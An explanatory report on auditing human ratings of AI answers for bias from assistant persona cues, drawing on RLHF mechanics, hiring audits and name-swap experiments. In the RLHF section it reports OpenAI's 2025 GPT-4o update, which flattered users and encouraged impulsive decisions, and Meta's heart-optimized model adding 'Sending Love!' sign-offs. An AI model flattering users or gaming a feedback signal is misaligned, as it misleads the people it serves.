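# Auditing human ratings of AI answers for bias triggered by the assistant's name, gender, voice or dialect

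## How human ratings train an assistant, and what a persona cue is

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude train them partly on people's opinions of their answers. Some of these people are raters paid to score or compare answers, and others are users who press a thumbs-up button or leave a heart while doing something else. Many assistants also have features that suggest a speaker, such as a name, a voice, a gender, an accent, or a way of talking that people associate with a particular group. If a rater gives the same answer a lower score when it seems to come from a woman, or from a speaker of African American English, that score enters the training data looking like any other judgement of quality.

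Social scientists test employers for this kind of bias with correspondence audits, in which they send out identical job applications under randomly assigned names and compare the replies. Applying the method to AI answers requires some knowledge of how ratings are used to train an assistant, and of how much of an answer changes when its apparent speaker changes.

### From a verdict to a score

The standard technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they have the assistant write new answers, score each one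 with the reward model, and adjust the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model replaces the human raters in this last step, so no person needs to read the new answers.

Training on human ratings usually starts with pairwise comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) documents an early case at Anthropic in detail. Paid crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two possible answers at each turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one. Anthropic mostly let them decide what "helpful" meant. The company collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons this way, and discarded any where the worker reported only the faintest preference.

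The crowdworkers' judgments were noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with them about 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work, although their instructions said that lying isn't helpful. When Anthropic chose which workers to keep, roughly 20 people had produced about 80 percent of the data, so the habits of a few people could strongly influence the data.

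To turn such choices into scores, developers generally use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired contests:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the reward model's score for answer A, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose A scores 1.3 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 0.8, e^(−0.8) is about 0.45, and 1/1.45 is about 0.69, so the formula predicts that 69 raters in 100 would pick A. Scores of 101.3 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference.

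The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate the score gap from the raters' choices. If raters pick A 69 percent of the time, the odds are 69 to 31. The natural logarithm of those odds, called the logit, is 0.8, which is the score gap that fits the data. A logit of 0 is an even chance, and a logit of 0.2 is about 55 percent, so even a gap that small gives A about five more wins per hundred comparisons than an even chance would.

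During training, the reward model receives a penalty of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) for each comparison. With the gap of 0.8 above, the penalty is 0.37 if the rater chose A and 1.17 if the rater chose B. Developers adjust the model to minimize the average penalty, which moves its scores towards the raters' choices. Bai and colleagues found that, for a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, the score gaps matched the rate at which crowdworkers preferred one answer to the other. A model that predicts raters accurately will also predict their prejudices, to the extent that its input contains information correlated with them.

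### Thumbs and hearts

Pairwise comparison suits paid work because each comparison requires generating two answers and having someone read both. Users normally see one answer, so they give a single-answer rating, such as a star score or a thumbs up. The difference matters for bias because a fixed bonus for the assistant's persona cancels out when both answers in a comparison receive it, but remains in a single-answer rating.

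*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained on this kind of feedback, using the heart emoji that people could attach to its chatbot's messages. Only about one message in a thousand got a heart, and the hearts clustered in emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. The team trained a reward model on a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, to estimate the probability that an answer would get one. They then checked the model against ten earlier versions of the chatbot that nobody had optimized for hearts. Its average predicted score for each version correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that version had received from real users.

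They then trained the model using the heart score alongside two other reward models, for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). With the heart score at a weight of 0.1, users in a live test left 9.7 percent more hearts than they did for a version trained without it; at 0.3, they left 28 percent more. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. When training pushed too hard for hearts, the model also began ending its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!", and its helpfulness scores fell. People often use a heart to end a conversation warmly, so the training had reinforced a feature that was associated with hearts but had little to do with the quality of the answer.

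OpenAI had a more public case of this in 2025. On 24 and 25 April, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the assistant noticeably sycophantic. The assistant flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". Some expert testers had said before launch that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users in its trial seemed to like it, then began rolling the update back on 28 April.

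OpenAI changed several things at once and offered its explanation as an early assessment, so the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also didn't involve names or voices. But it does establish that OpenAI has used ordinary users' ratings to train a very widely used assistant.

Under the terms in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one answer lets the company train on the whole conversation, even if the user has otherwise opted out of training. Anthropic has a similar arrangement for its business products. According to its *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the entire conversation with each rating, including any custom styles and model settings, for up to five years. The stored styles are useful to an auditor because they show whether the user had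 set the assistant to write in a particular manner.

It is harder to say how much human ratings still matter. RLHF used to be nearly all of the training after a model's initial training on text, but it is now one part among several. Much of the preference data now comes from other AI models because it is far cheaper. Lambert estimates that one human preference in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from an AI costs less than a cent. He also notes that the balance between the two in the latest models is not public, and that companies across the industry still treat human data as a major advantage. His rule of thumb is that human data is high in noise and low in bias, and AI data is the reverse. But "low in bias" here means relative to AI judges, so human raters may still lean one way when the apparent speaker changes.

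### What people reward without being asked

There are good reasons to suspect that persona cues might bias ratings. Raters are known to favour long answers, familiar formatting and agreement with their own views. Lambert adds that users can think a model less intelligent if it replies too fast, regardless of what the answer says. He also says that nobody has studied well how small interface changes affect users, and a name at the top of a chat window is one such change.

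*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on unasked-for features. It reanalyses 29,347 answers scored by 1,396 people in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Crowdworkers first said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity, then scored answers from 21 models on a scale of 1 to 100. Each person scored up to four answers to the same opening prompt, so the paper compares answers within a conversation, which removes differences between generous and stingy scorers and between easy and hard questions. It also adjusts for which model wrote each answer and where the answer appeared on the screen.

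Length had the strongest influence on scores, though the survey had never mentioned it. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.56 points higher. Lists and headings added 1.93 points per standard deviation, and refusal language ("as an AI, I can't...") subtracted 2.14. Relevance to the prompt added 3.69. Cautionary phrases, which the researchers had chosen to represent the safety that people said they valued, added 0.05, which is effectively nothing. The best and worst scores within a conversation typically differed by 52 points, so none of these features alone determines which answer scores best. But the five features that the survey left out explained at least as much of the variation in scores as the seven that the researchers had designed to match the survey.

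The 5.56-point length effect can't be treated as pure error, because the work is observational and a longer answer may contain more of what the person needed. The crude word-counting measures are also a weak stand-in for qualities like factuality. In later turns of the conversation, when both answers came from the same model, the length effect was smaller, at 1.84 points.

The most important finding for an audit is that participants' reasons for preferring an answer closely followed their impressions of it but hardly tracked its measurable features. When asked after each conversation, people who found the winning answer factual tended to say they chose it for that reason. Yet the impressions themselves were related to the measurable features, and longer answers struck people as more factual. A rater can therefore sincerely say "I picked it because it was more accurate" when something else,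 such as length, also influenced the choice. If raters can miss the effect of length, which anyone can see, asking them whether the assistant's gender affected their score is unlikely to reveal bias, so an audit has to vary the gender and measure whether the score changes.

### Whose persona, and how much changes with it

A persona cue is anything shown with an answer that suggests who the assistant is. A large body of work on names and chatbots varies the user's name instead of the assistant's.

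For OpenAI's study *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025) replayed stored prompts to ChatGPT with different user names attached and compared the answers. In one extreme example, the prompt asked for five simple projects "for ece". With the name Anthony, 95 percent of the answers suggested projects in electrical and computer engineering. With the name Ashley, about half did, and the rest were about early childhood education. Across 100,000 real chats judged by a second AI model, the team found no statistically significant difference in answer quality by the gender or race a name suggests. The rate of harmful gender stereotypes, averaged within each subject area, was a fraction of one percent.

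That study measures the assistant's answers, whereas an audit of ratings keeps the answer as constant as possible and measures the scores people give it. A company could do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, its assistant might treat users named Ashley and Anthony identically, while its raters prefer the same paragraph when it comes from an assistant called Anthony rather than one called Ashley.

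Eloundou and colleagues also point out that swapping a name doesn't capture differences in how people in different groups write or what they write about. The same limit applies to swapping the assistant's name, because a name is only one sign of a speaker, and other signs, such as voice or dialect, change more than the label on an answer.

Suppose an assistant explains how to recover a rental deposit. An experimenter shows the explanation to half the raters under the name Emily and to the other half under the name Michael. The two versions are a matched pair, meaning two versions of an answer that differ only in the persona cue, or as nearly so as the cue allows. Here the text is identical, so if the experimenter assigned the names at random, any gap in average score beyond chance comes from the name. The same is true of a line that labels the assistant female or male. A gap caused by a name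 may not be due to gender, however, since names also hint at age, class and ethnicity.

A voice cue changes how an answer sounds but not its words. OpenAI reports that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features like Voice and Dictation, though this may include people who only dictate and never hear a spoken reply. Android Authority reported that Google's Gemini Live lets people change the assistant's accent. OpenAI describes its voice Cove as "Composed and direct" and its voice Breeze as "Animated and earnest". If listeners scored Cove's answers higher, they might be responding to the kind of person they imagined, or they might prefer to hear tax advice delivered calmly. One voice may also be clearer over a phone speaker. An experimenter can match the voices' speed and loudness, but any gap in scores will still reflect the whole recording, not just the imagined speaker.

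Dialect cues allow the least exact match between versions. An answer in African American English and one in standard American English can mean the same thing, but the words differ, so someone has to judge whether the rewriting preserved the meaning. The versions may also differ in length, formality and how easy they are for a given reader to follow. If the association between length and ratings in PRISM were causal, a version one standard deviation shorter would score five or six points lower out of a hundred, even if raters did not react to the speaker at all.

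Experimenters can control for length by matching the lengths of the answers, but they can't edit out a dialect's wording and keep the cue, because the wording is the cue. A rater who finds the dialect slow to read and a rater who thinks it sounds uneducated may both give an answer two stars. A developer might reasonably want to know about the first rater's difficulty, at least if the assistant will serve that reader. To distinguish the two reactions, the experimenter needs more than the score, such as how well each rater understood the answer or whether they speak the dialect.

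## Job applications with randomized names

A name is the easiest persona cue to swap, and social scientists have been swapping names on job applications for decades. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest employers in the United States. They sent each company enough applications to estimate its bias separately. An auditor of AI ratings would also want enough ratings from each rater to estimate that rater's bias.

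### How the audit worked

The researchers picked companies that regularly advertised entry-level jobs online in many parts of the country. At each company they aimed to send eight applications to each of 125 jobs, all in different counties. They sent the applications in pairs, leaving a day or two between pairs so that employers would be less likely to notice. In each pair, they randomly gave one application a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name.

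A first name counted as distinctive if more than 90 percent of the people who had it were of one race. The researchers paired first and last names to make about 500 full names for each combination of race and gender. Software also drew each applicant's age, school, work history and résumé layout at random. The researchers then monitored the applicants' phone numbers and email addresses and recorded whether the employer tried to contact them within 30 days.

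The two applications in a pair differed in more than the name, because an employer who received the same résumé twice under different names would probably notice. Across the whole experiment, though, applications with white names and Black names had nearly the same mix of ages, regions and genders. Chance left a few small differences. For example, 48.5 percent of the applications with Black names listed an associate degree, compared with 47.6 percent of those with white names. Such differences tend to shrink as the sample grows.

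Randomly assigning names to applications identifies the effect of the name because no qualification can systematically go with a particular name. When researchers compare real applicants, they can never be sure that they know everything the employer knew, so a gap between two groups might reflect a qualification missing from the data.

Employers contacted 25.1 percent of the applicants with white names and 23.0 percent of those with Black names. After adjusting for the other randomized features, Kline and colleagues estimated the gap at 2.1 percentage points, or about 9 percent of the contact rate for Black names. The gap is about 0.12 in logits. A bias of that size in a rater's choice between two equally good answers would turn an even split into roughly 53 to 47.

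The gap varied a lot between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, almost as large as the average gap. The researchers estimated that the most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

The researchers also tried to identify which companies discriminated. Testing each of the 108 companies separately at the usual 5 percent level would have flagged about five by chance, even if none discriminated. So they capped the false discovery rate, the expected share of mistakes among the flagged companies, at 5 percent. They flagged 23 companies for discriminating against Black applicants and expected at least 22 of those flags to be correct.

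### An average gap of zero

The average gender gap was almost exactly zero, and the sample was large enough to rule out an average difference of more than about 0.6 points in either direction. An auditor who looked only at this average might have concluded that large American employers ignore gender when deciding whom to call.

Gender gaps varied more between companies than racial gaps did, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women to a roughly equal extent, so the biases cancelled out on average. Employers tended to favour women in apparel stores and in jobs dealing with customers, and men in durable goods wholesale and in jobs requiring manual skills. Racial gaps did not cancel out because they ran in one direction. The data were consistent with every company either favouring white names or treating the two groups equally.

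| | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap in contact rate | 2.1 points, favouring white names | about 0 |
| Standard deviation between companies | 1.9 points | 2.7 points |
| Companies flagged at a 5 percent false discovery rate | 23 | 1 |

The effect of a female name, zero on average, also depended on the applicant's race, a pattern called an interaction. A female name raised the contact rate by 0.7 points for white applicants and lowered it by 0.7 points for Black applicants. Neither change was clearly distinguishable from chance on its own, but the 1.4-point difference between them was statistically significant.

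Biases in ratings of AI answers could cancel out in the same ways. Suppose half of a company's raters add half a star to any answer from an assistant called Emily, and the other half take half a star off. The average effect of the name is zero, but the training data stay balanced only if both groups supply the same number of ratings. Relying on that is risky when a few people do most of the work, as they did in Anthropic's early data collection. Raters might also score Emily higher on relationship advice and lower on car repair, and an average over all topics would miss both effects.

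### Separating spread from noise

Estimated gaps would differ between companies even if no employer cared about gender. Suppose a company contacts 24 percent of applicants and receives 500 applications under male names and 500 under female names. The estimated gap would have a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points. Among 108 such estimates, some would look like serious discrimination by chance alone.

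Kline and colleagues therefore subtracted the spread that chance would produce from the spread they observed:

true variance ≈ (1 / (F − 1)) Σ (d_f − d̄)² − (1 / F) Σ s_f²

Here F is the number of companies, d_f is the estimated gap at company f, d̄ is the average of those estimates, and s_f is the standard error of the estimate for company f. The first term is the variance of the estimated gaps. The second is the average squared standard error, which is how much variance to expect from noise. (The researchers also multiply the result by 107/108, which barely changes it.)

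For example, if the estimated gaps had a standard deviation of 3.8 points and every standard error was 2.7 points, the observed variance would be about 14.4, and noise would account for about 7.3 of it. The remaining 7.1 would be the variance of the true gaps, so their standard deviation would be about 2.7 points. If the estimated gaps had a standard deviation of only 2.7 points, there would be no evidence that the companies differed.

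The researchers checked their answer by comparing the five waves in which they had sent the applications. Chance differences in one wave are independent of those in another, so luck is a poor explanation if the same companies favor the same group in different waves. Using only the part of each company's gap that persisted across waves, they estimated a standard deviation of 2.9 points for gender and 1.7 for race. A similar comparison across states gave 2.7 and 1.8.

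Showing that companies differ in how much they discriminate is easier than identifying which ones discriminate. Gender gaps varied more across companies than racial gaps did, but Kline and colleagues could flag only one company for gender discrimination, an apparel retailer that discriminated against men. They estimated that fewer companies discriminate by gender than by race, so a large gender gap at any one company was more likely to be due to chance. Similarly, an auditor of ratings may be able to show that raters disagree about female-named assistants but not which raters are biased.

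### The experiment with Emily and Lakisha

Kline and colleagues took part of their list of names from a famous earlier experiment. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered about 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. Researchers in Britain had already used written applications to test for discrimination, but prominent American studies had sent trained actors to interviews. The actors differed from one another, and because they knew what the study was about, they might have behaved in ways that produced the expected result, a risk that résumés avoid.

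Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names that were much more common among one racial group in Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each name. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but which few respondents associated with Black people. This step matters for any audit because a cue that people don't notice will seem to have no effect.

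Résumés with white names received callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, and those with Black names 6.45 percent. A white name increased callbacks about as much as eight more years of work experience. For white names, the callback rate rose from 8.5 percent for lower-quality résumés to 10.8 percent for higher-quality ones, but for Black names it rose only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent.

A later résumé experiment by Deming and colleagues did not replicate the racial gap, and Simonsohn (2016), in *Greg vs. Jamal*, examined why. But Kline and colleagues sent about 17 times as many applications as Bertrand and Mullainathan and again found a gap in favour of white names. It was smaller than the original 3.2 points and close to the gaps of 2.4 and 2.6 points in two other recent American experiments. The direction of the effect now looks well established, though its size depends on the employers and probably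 on the names.

### Race or class?

Names like Lakisha and Jamal may suggest a poorer background as well as a race, and randomization can't show which of the two employers reacted to. Gaddis (2017) found that people were less likely to perceive a name as Black if it was more common among the children of highly educated Black mothers (Jalen, Nia) than among those of less educated ones (DaShawn, Tanisha). Researchers who pick the names that most clearly signal race may therefore also be picking names that signal class. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) bases the conclusion in its title on five surveys with more than 11,000 responses in total. Gaddis has warned that this problem calls into question the validity of thousands of experiments.

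To test whether employers were reacting to class, Bertrand and Mullainathan looked up how many mothers of babies with each name had finished high school. If class explained the results, names with better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks within each race and gender. The correlation was slightly negative in all four groups. Aisha, for example, had a callback rate of 2.2 percent, although 77 percent of the mothers had finished high school, while Latonya had a callback rate of 9.1 percent with 31 percent of mothers having finished. These rates are noisy because there were only about 200 résumés for each female name and 70 for each male name. Kline and colleagues had far more data and also found no significant differences between first names within the same race and gender.

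These tests count against the idea that employers draw fine class distinctions among Black names. They are weaker evidence against the idea that employers make a cruder assumption, that everyone with a distinctively Black name is poor. That assumption would lower the callback rate for all the Black names, so comparisons within the group couldn't detect it.

For an audit of AI ratings, the objection affects what to call the bias more than whether it exists. If raters mark down an answer because its supposed author sounds working-class, they are still scoring something other than the answer, and a developer would want to know. But the auditor shouldn't report a racial or gender bias based on only two names. Using many names for each group, as Kline and colleagues did, at least prevents one unusual name from determining the result.

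### Guessing what the résumé leaves out

A more technical objection applies even if employers think the two groups are equally good on average. Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, considered an employer who contacts every applicant whose perceived quality exceeds a threshold. Researchers can make the quality shown on the résumés equal, but the employer has to guess the rest. Suppose the guesses have the same average for both groups but vary more for Black applicants. Black applicants then get more of the unusually favourable guesses that can lift someone with a weak résumé above the threshold, and more of the unusually bad guesses that can put someone with a strong résumé below it.

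In symbols, the chance of contact is:

P(contact) = Φ((x + γ − c) / s)

Here x is the quality shown on the résumé, c is the bar, γ is any bonus or penalty for the applicant's race, and s is the spread of the guesses. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. In one of Heckman's examples, nobody discriminates, so γ is 0 for everyone, but s is 1.5 for Black applicants and 1 for white applicants. If c is 0 and the résumés are weak (x = −1), employers contact 25 percent of Black applicants and 16 percent of white ones. If the résumés are strong (x = 1), they contact 75 percent of Black applicants and 84 percent of white ones. The same employers therefore appear to favour Black applicants when researchers send weak résumés and white applicants when they send strong ones. Heckman concluded that audits can find discrimination where there is none and miss it where it exists.

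*Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) provides a correction. More variable guesses also make credentials count for less, because the formula divides any improvement in x by a larger s. If an audit includes both weaker and stronger résumés, researchers can compare how much credentials help each group, use that to estimate the relative spread of the guesses, and then solve for γ.

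Bertrand and Mullainathan had varied the quality of their résumés, so Neumark could apply the method to their data. Credentials helped Black applicants less, which implied that the guesses about them were 15 to 37 percent more variable, depending on the analysis. Because callback rates were low, this extra variability would have helped Black applicants and hidden part of the penalty against them. Neumark estimated the penalty itself at 5.4 to 8.6 percentage points, compared with about 3 in the ordinary analysis. These estimates are imprecise, and the difference in variability was not statistically significant.

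The correction also assumes that a credential is worth the same to an employer under either name. Bertrand and Mullainathan, however, suggested that busy employers may stop reading when they see a Black name. Credentials would then help Black applicants less because some employers never read them, and the correction would wrongly count this as more variable guesses. Neumark tested whether different credentials lost value in the same proportion, as his model predicts, and the data were consistent with that. But all the credentials would also lose value together if some employers stopped reading, so the test can't easily distinguish the two explanations.

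Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied the correction for Heckman's objection to the ten experiments with suitable data. The findings of housing discrimination held up. In the labour market, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Some of the lost significance may reflect the uncertainty that the correction adds, so this doesn't show that half of the original findings were wrong. It does suggest that researchers should vary the quality of the applications they send.

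### From employers to raters

In an audit of AI ratings, the rater corresponds to the company and the score to the callback. The same formula separates spread from noise, using each rater's estimated bias instead of each company's.

Heckman's objection applies only partly to ratings of AI answers. It depends on a yes-or-no decision, and Neumark notes that the problem largely disappears when the outcome is a continuous quantity, such as a wage or a price quote. A score out of 100 is close to continuous. A thumbs up is more like a callback, since a user presumably gives one when an answer meets some personal standard. An auditor who collects thumbs ratings should therefore include answers of clearly different quality, so that Neumark's correction can be applied. A five-star scale can also behave like a yes-or-no decision if nearly every answer gets either four or five stars. Raters also have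 less to guess about than employers do, because they can see the whole answer. But they often can't check whether a medical or legal answer is correct, and may rely on assumptions about the speaker instead.

Some features of the hiring experiments are hard to reproduce with raters. Kline and colleagues planned about 1,000 applications per company, but few raters will score that many answers under swapped names, so estimates for individual raters will be much noisier. Employers also believed the applicants were real and didn't suspect a test. Ordinary users are less likely than paid raters to suspect one, because paid raters know that someone will look at their scores. A rater who sees the same answer twice under different names will guess the purpose. The auditor can avoid this by giving the two versions to different raters, or by randomizing names across many different answers, as the hiring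 researchers did with résumés.

The biggest difference between hiring and rating is that an employer who reads Lakisha's résumé is deciding whether to call a person, while a rater who scores an answer from an assistant called Lakisha usually knows that no such person exists. Raters may therefore ignore the name, and hiring experiments can't show whether they do.

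## Human chat agents and teachers shown under swapped names

A customer using a company's live chat is in much the same position as someone rating an AI assistant, because the name above the replies may be the only clue to who is writing them. Several research teams have changed the displayed name, gender or ethnicity of the real person answering, then recorded what customers bought or how they rated the service.

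### The travel agency experiment

The closest precedent is *Customer Discrimination in the Workplace* (Kelley, Lane and colleagues, 2023), a study with an online travel agency that sells flights and hotels, mostly for trips within Africa. From January to October 2019, software gave each of six sales agents, all women, a new first name every working day, with an even chance of a man's or a woman's. The names came from a list of 1,198 that a local team had drawn from school yearbooks. Customers who opened the chat window saw only the agent's name and a short greeting.

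A browser plugin hid the display name from the agent, so if a customer typed "Thanks, Steve", the agent saw "Thanks, Agent". The company had told the agents that it might change their display names to learn how customers responded to different agents, but it didn't mention gender. A program assigned customers to agents, so neither could choose the other.

The sample was 2,655 chats with customers from 70 countries, 87 percent of them in Africa. The researchers compared chats that the same agent handled in the same month under male and female names. Under male names, 7.6 percent of chats led to a purchase within 48 hours. Under female names, the rate was 3.8 points lower, or half as high. The gap is about 0.73 logits, six times the racial gap in the large American hiring audit. A bias of that size in a rater's choice between two equally good answers would turn an even split into roughly 68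 to 32.

The true effect could be much smaller. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 6.3 points, and the bottom of that range is only about 0.2 in logits. Purchases were rare, and the name changed daily instead of with each customer. If an agent had a slow connection one day, it would have affected only customers who saw that day's name. The chats came from 337 agent working days, so the experiment had fewer independent trials than the number of chats suggests. An AI company could avoid this problem by drawing a new name for each conversation. Still, the fall ranged from 41 to 58 percent across eight versions of the analysis, so the result didn't depend on any one of them.

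The name had smaller effects on what customers wrote. About 68 percent of customers replied to agents with male names. The rate was 2 percentage points lower for agents with female names, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Agents with female names sent about one extra message per hundred chats before getting a reply. Research assistants who didn't know the assigned gender also coded the tone of each chat. Customers who replied showed some emotion, such as happiness or impatience, in 8.9 percent of chats under male names, and the rate was 3.1 points lower under female names. Customers who began with a general question were 10 points less likely to go on to book when the agent had a female name. Customers did not haggle with or harass agents with female names more than those with male names.

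Kelley and colleagues conclude that customers were less interested in dealing with women, but they don't expect these measures to explain the whole fall in sales. An auditor who looked for rude messages would have missed this bias.

The names could have suggested more than gender, but differences between names of the same gender had no detectable effect. The researchers had drawn the names from yearbooks, so they were an ordinary mix. The researchers also used Ohio voter records to estimate the typical age of people with each name and the poverty of their neighbourhoods. Neither predicted purchases, though African customers may associate the names with different things than people in Ohio do.

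In a separate set of almost 8,900 chats, the actual men and women on the company's staff made sales at nearly the same rate, so its ordinary sales records gave no sign of a problem. Kelley and colleagues infer that the women were better at the job and that customers' bias cancelled their advantage. This is only suggestive, because the two sets of chats weren't fully comparable. The same thing could happen with AI ratings. If an assistant with a female voice and another with a male voice get equal ratings, the one with the female voice may be giving better answers while raters mark it down for its voice.

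### Dislike or low expectations?

Economists distinguish taste-based discrimination, in which people would rather not deal with members of a group, from statistical discrimination, in which they treat membership of the group as a clue to something they can't observe, such as competence. If customers were using the agent's gender as a clue, it should matter less as they learn more about the agent.

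Kelley and colleagues divided the customers who replied into three groups by the length of the chat. Female names reduced purchases by 39 percent in the shortest chats, 83 percent in the middle group and 53 percent in the longest. The effect didn't fade in longer chats, which the researchers call "some evidence" against statistical discrimination.

This evidence is weak. The fall in the shortest chats could be due to chance, and the name may have influenced which customers stayed to talk, although the researchers found no clear sign of this. More importantly, the average chat contained only 73 words, and a customer who thought women made worse travel agents could read that much about hotel prices without changing their mind. The researchers also say they weren't trying to separate the two kinds of discrimination.

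Either kind of bias would distort ratings of AI answers, but the remedies might differ. If the company gives raters a way to check an answer, those who treat a male name as a sign of accuracy may stop doing so, but those who just dislike hearing from Emily probably won't change their ratings. Comparing the bias on answers that raters can check with the bias on answers they can't would help tell these two groups apart.

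### Why the agents couldn't see their names

People may work differently when they know what customers can see about them. Chung, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Sided Impacts of Service Provider’s Identity Disclosure in e-Customer Service Platforms*, tested this on a complaint-handling platform with 75,041 customers and 1,280 service providers at 672 companies. Disclosing providers' identities improved their performance, especially among inexperienced staff with many colleagues. The researchers attribute this to a stronger sense of personal responsibility. Customers were also more satisfied, but because they had received better service, their satisfaction can't be credited to the name alone.

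The travel agents didn't know which names the customers saw, so only the customers could react to the names directly. If an agent had known she was "Steve" for the day, she might have pushed harder for a sale, and the gap in purchases would have reflected her behaviour as well as the customers' bias.

The equivalent for an AI assistant is to show the name in the interface without sending it to the model. Telling a model "You are Emily" could change what it writes, and raters would then be scoring two different answers. The user's name had a similar effect in OpenAI's experiment, where it changed how ChatGPT read "ece".

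Keeping the name out of the instructions isn't enough, because users may type it. The travel agency's customers used the agent's name in 11 percent of the chats in which they replied. An AI company would need to replace the name before the message reached the model, as the plugin did. It would also have to handle users who ask the assistant what it is called. Words like "Sir" or "Miss" are harder to filter. Customers wrote such words in 1.3 percent of the travel chats, which could have revealed to the agent which gender the customer saw. When Kelley and colleagues excluded the days on which this happened, the result barely changed.

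Even perfect masking doesn't stop a name from changing the conversation. The travel agents sent slightly more messages under female names because customers were slower to engage, though the agents didn't know why. Similarly, a user who expects little from Emily might ask vaguer questions, get worse answers and give them fair but low ratings. The name would have caused the low ratings even though the user judged the answers without bias. To measure only bias in judging, an experimenter can have users write a question before they see any name and then rate the first answer, or have raters judge stored answers.

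### Two teachers who swapped identities

A small experiment with teachers is in one respect closer to AI feedback, because it involved rating someone rather than buying a flight. For *What's in a Name* (2014), MacNell, Driscoll and Hunt studied an online anthropology and sociology course at a public university in North Carolina. The course's two assistant instructors, a man and a woman, each taught one discussion group under their own identity and another under their colleague's. The professor randomly assigned students to the groups, and they dealt with their instructor only through email and discussion boards.

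Unlike the travel agents, the instructors knew about the study and which identity they were using. They tried to keep their teaching constant by posting comments and grades at the same times of day, three days a week, and applying the same detailed grading rubrics. They also gave similar accounts of their backgrounds. But they couldn't rule out unconscious differences in how they wrote as a man or as a woman.

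At the end of the course, students rated their instructor on a five-point scale. Promptness averaged 4.35 under the male identity and 3.55 under the female one, although the instructors had returned work at the same time under both. Fairness averaged 4.26 and 3.50, respectively. The male identity scored higher on all twelve questions that MacNell and colleagues combined into an overall index.

The promptness result is the most relevant to AI, because how quickly a teacher returns work is close to a matter of fact. If the promptness gap is real, companies that ask raters to score an answer's accuracy separately from its style may not be protecting the accuracy score from prejudice.

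Only 43 students gave ratings, in groups of 8 to 12, and the gap in the overall index was significant only at the 10 percent level, not the usual 5 percent. *Student evaluations of teaching (mostly) do not measure teaching effectiveness* (Boring, Ottoboni and Stark, 2016) reanalysed the data with a permutation test, which doesn't require the usual assumptions about how ratings are distributed. If an instructor's apparent gender made no difference, each student would have given the same scores in either of that instructor's two groups. A computer can therefore reshuffle the students between the two groups many times and count how often a gap as large as the real one appears.

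Boring and colleagues took the results as evidence of bias. But Uttl and Violo (2021), in *Small samples, unreasonable generalizations, and outliers*, point out that the permutation test for the overall rating gave a p-value of 0.12, meaning that about 12 percent of reshuffles would produce a gap at least that large. They also noticed that three students, all in groups with the female identity, had given the lowest possible score on all or nearly all questions. Without those three, the promptness gap falls from 0.80 to 0.35 and the fairness gap from 0.76 to 0.50, and neither is statistically significant. On some other questions, such as the quality of feedback, the gap disappears.

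Leaving out the three students is debatable, because they were real raters and bias might appear as an occasional very harsh rating instead of a small deduction by everyone. The professor assigned students at random, so chance alone would put any three of them under the female identity about 9 percent of the time (20/43 × 19/42 × 18/41). That is mildly suspicious but far from proof. The calculation also treats the students as independent, but members of a discussion group could see one another's posts, so one bad exchange with an instructor might have lowered several ratings.

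The experiment is therefore weak evidence that students penalize women in general. With one man and one woman teaching, it couldn't have shown that even with much larger groups. Khazan and colleagues later ran an identity swap with just one teaching assistant and two sections of a course, which drew similar criticism from Uttl and Violo (2021), in *Gender bias in student evaluation of teaching or a mirage?*

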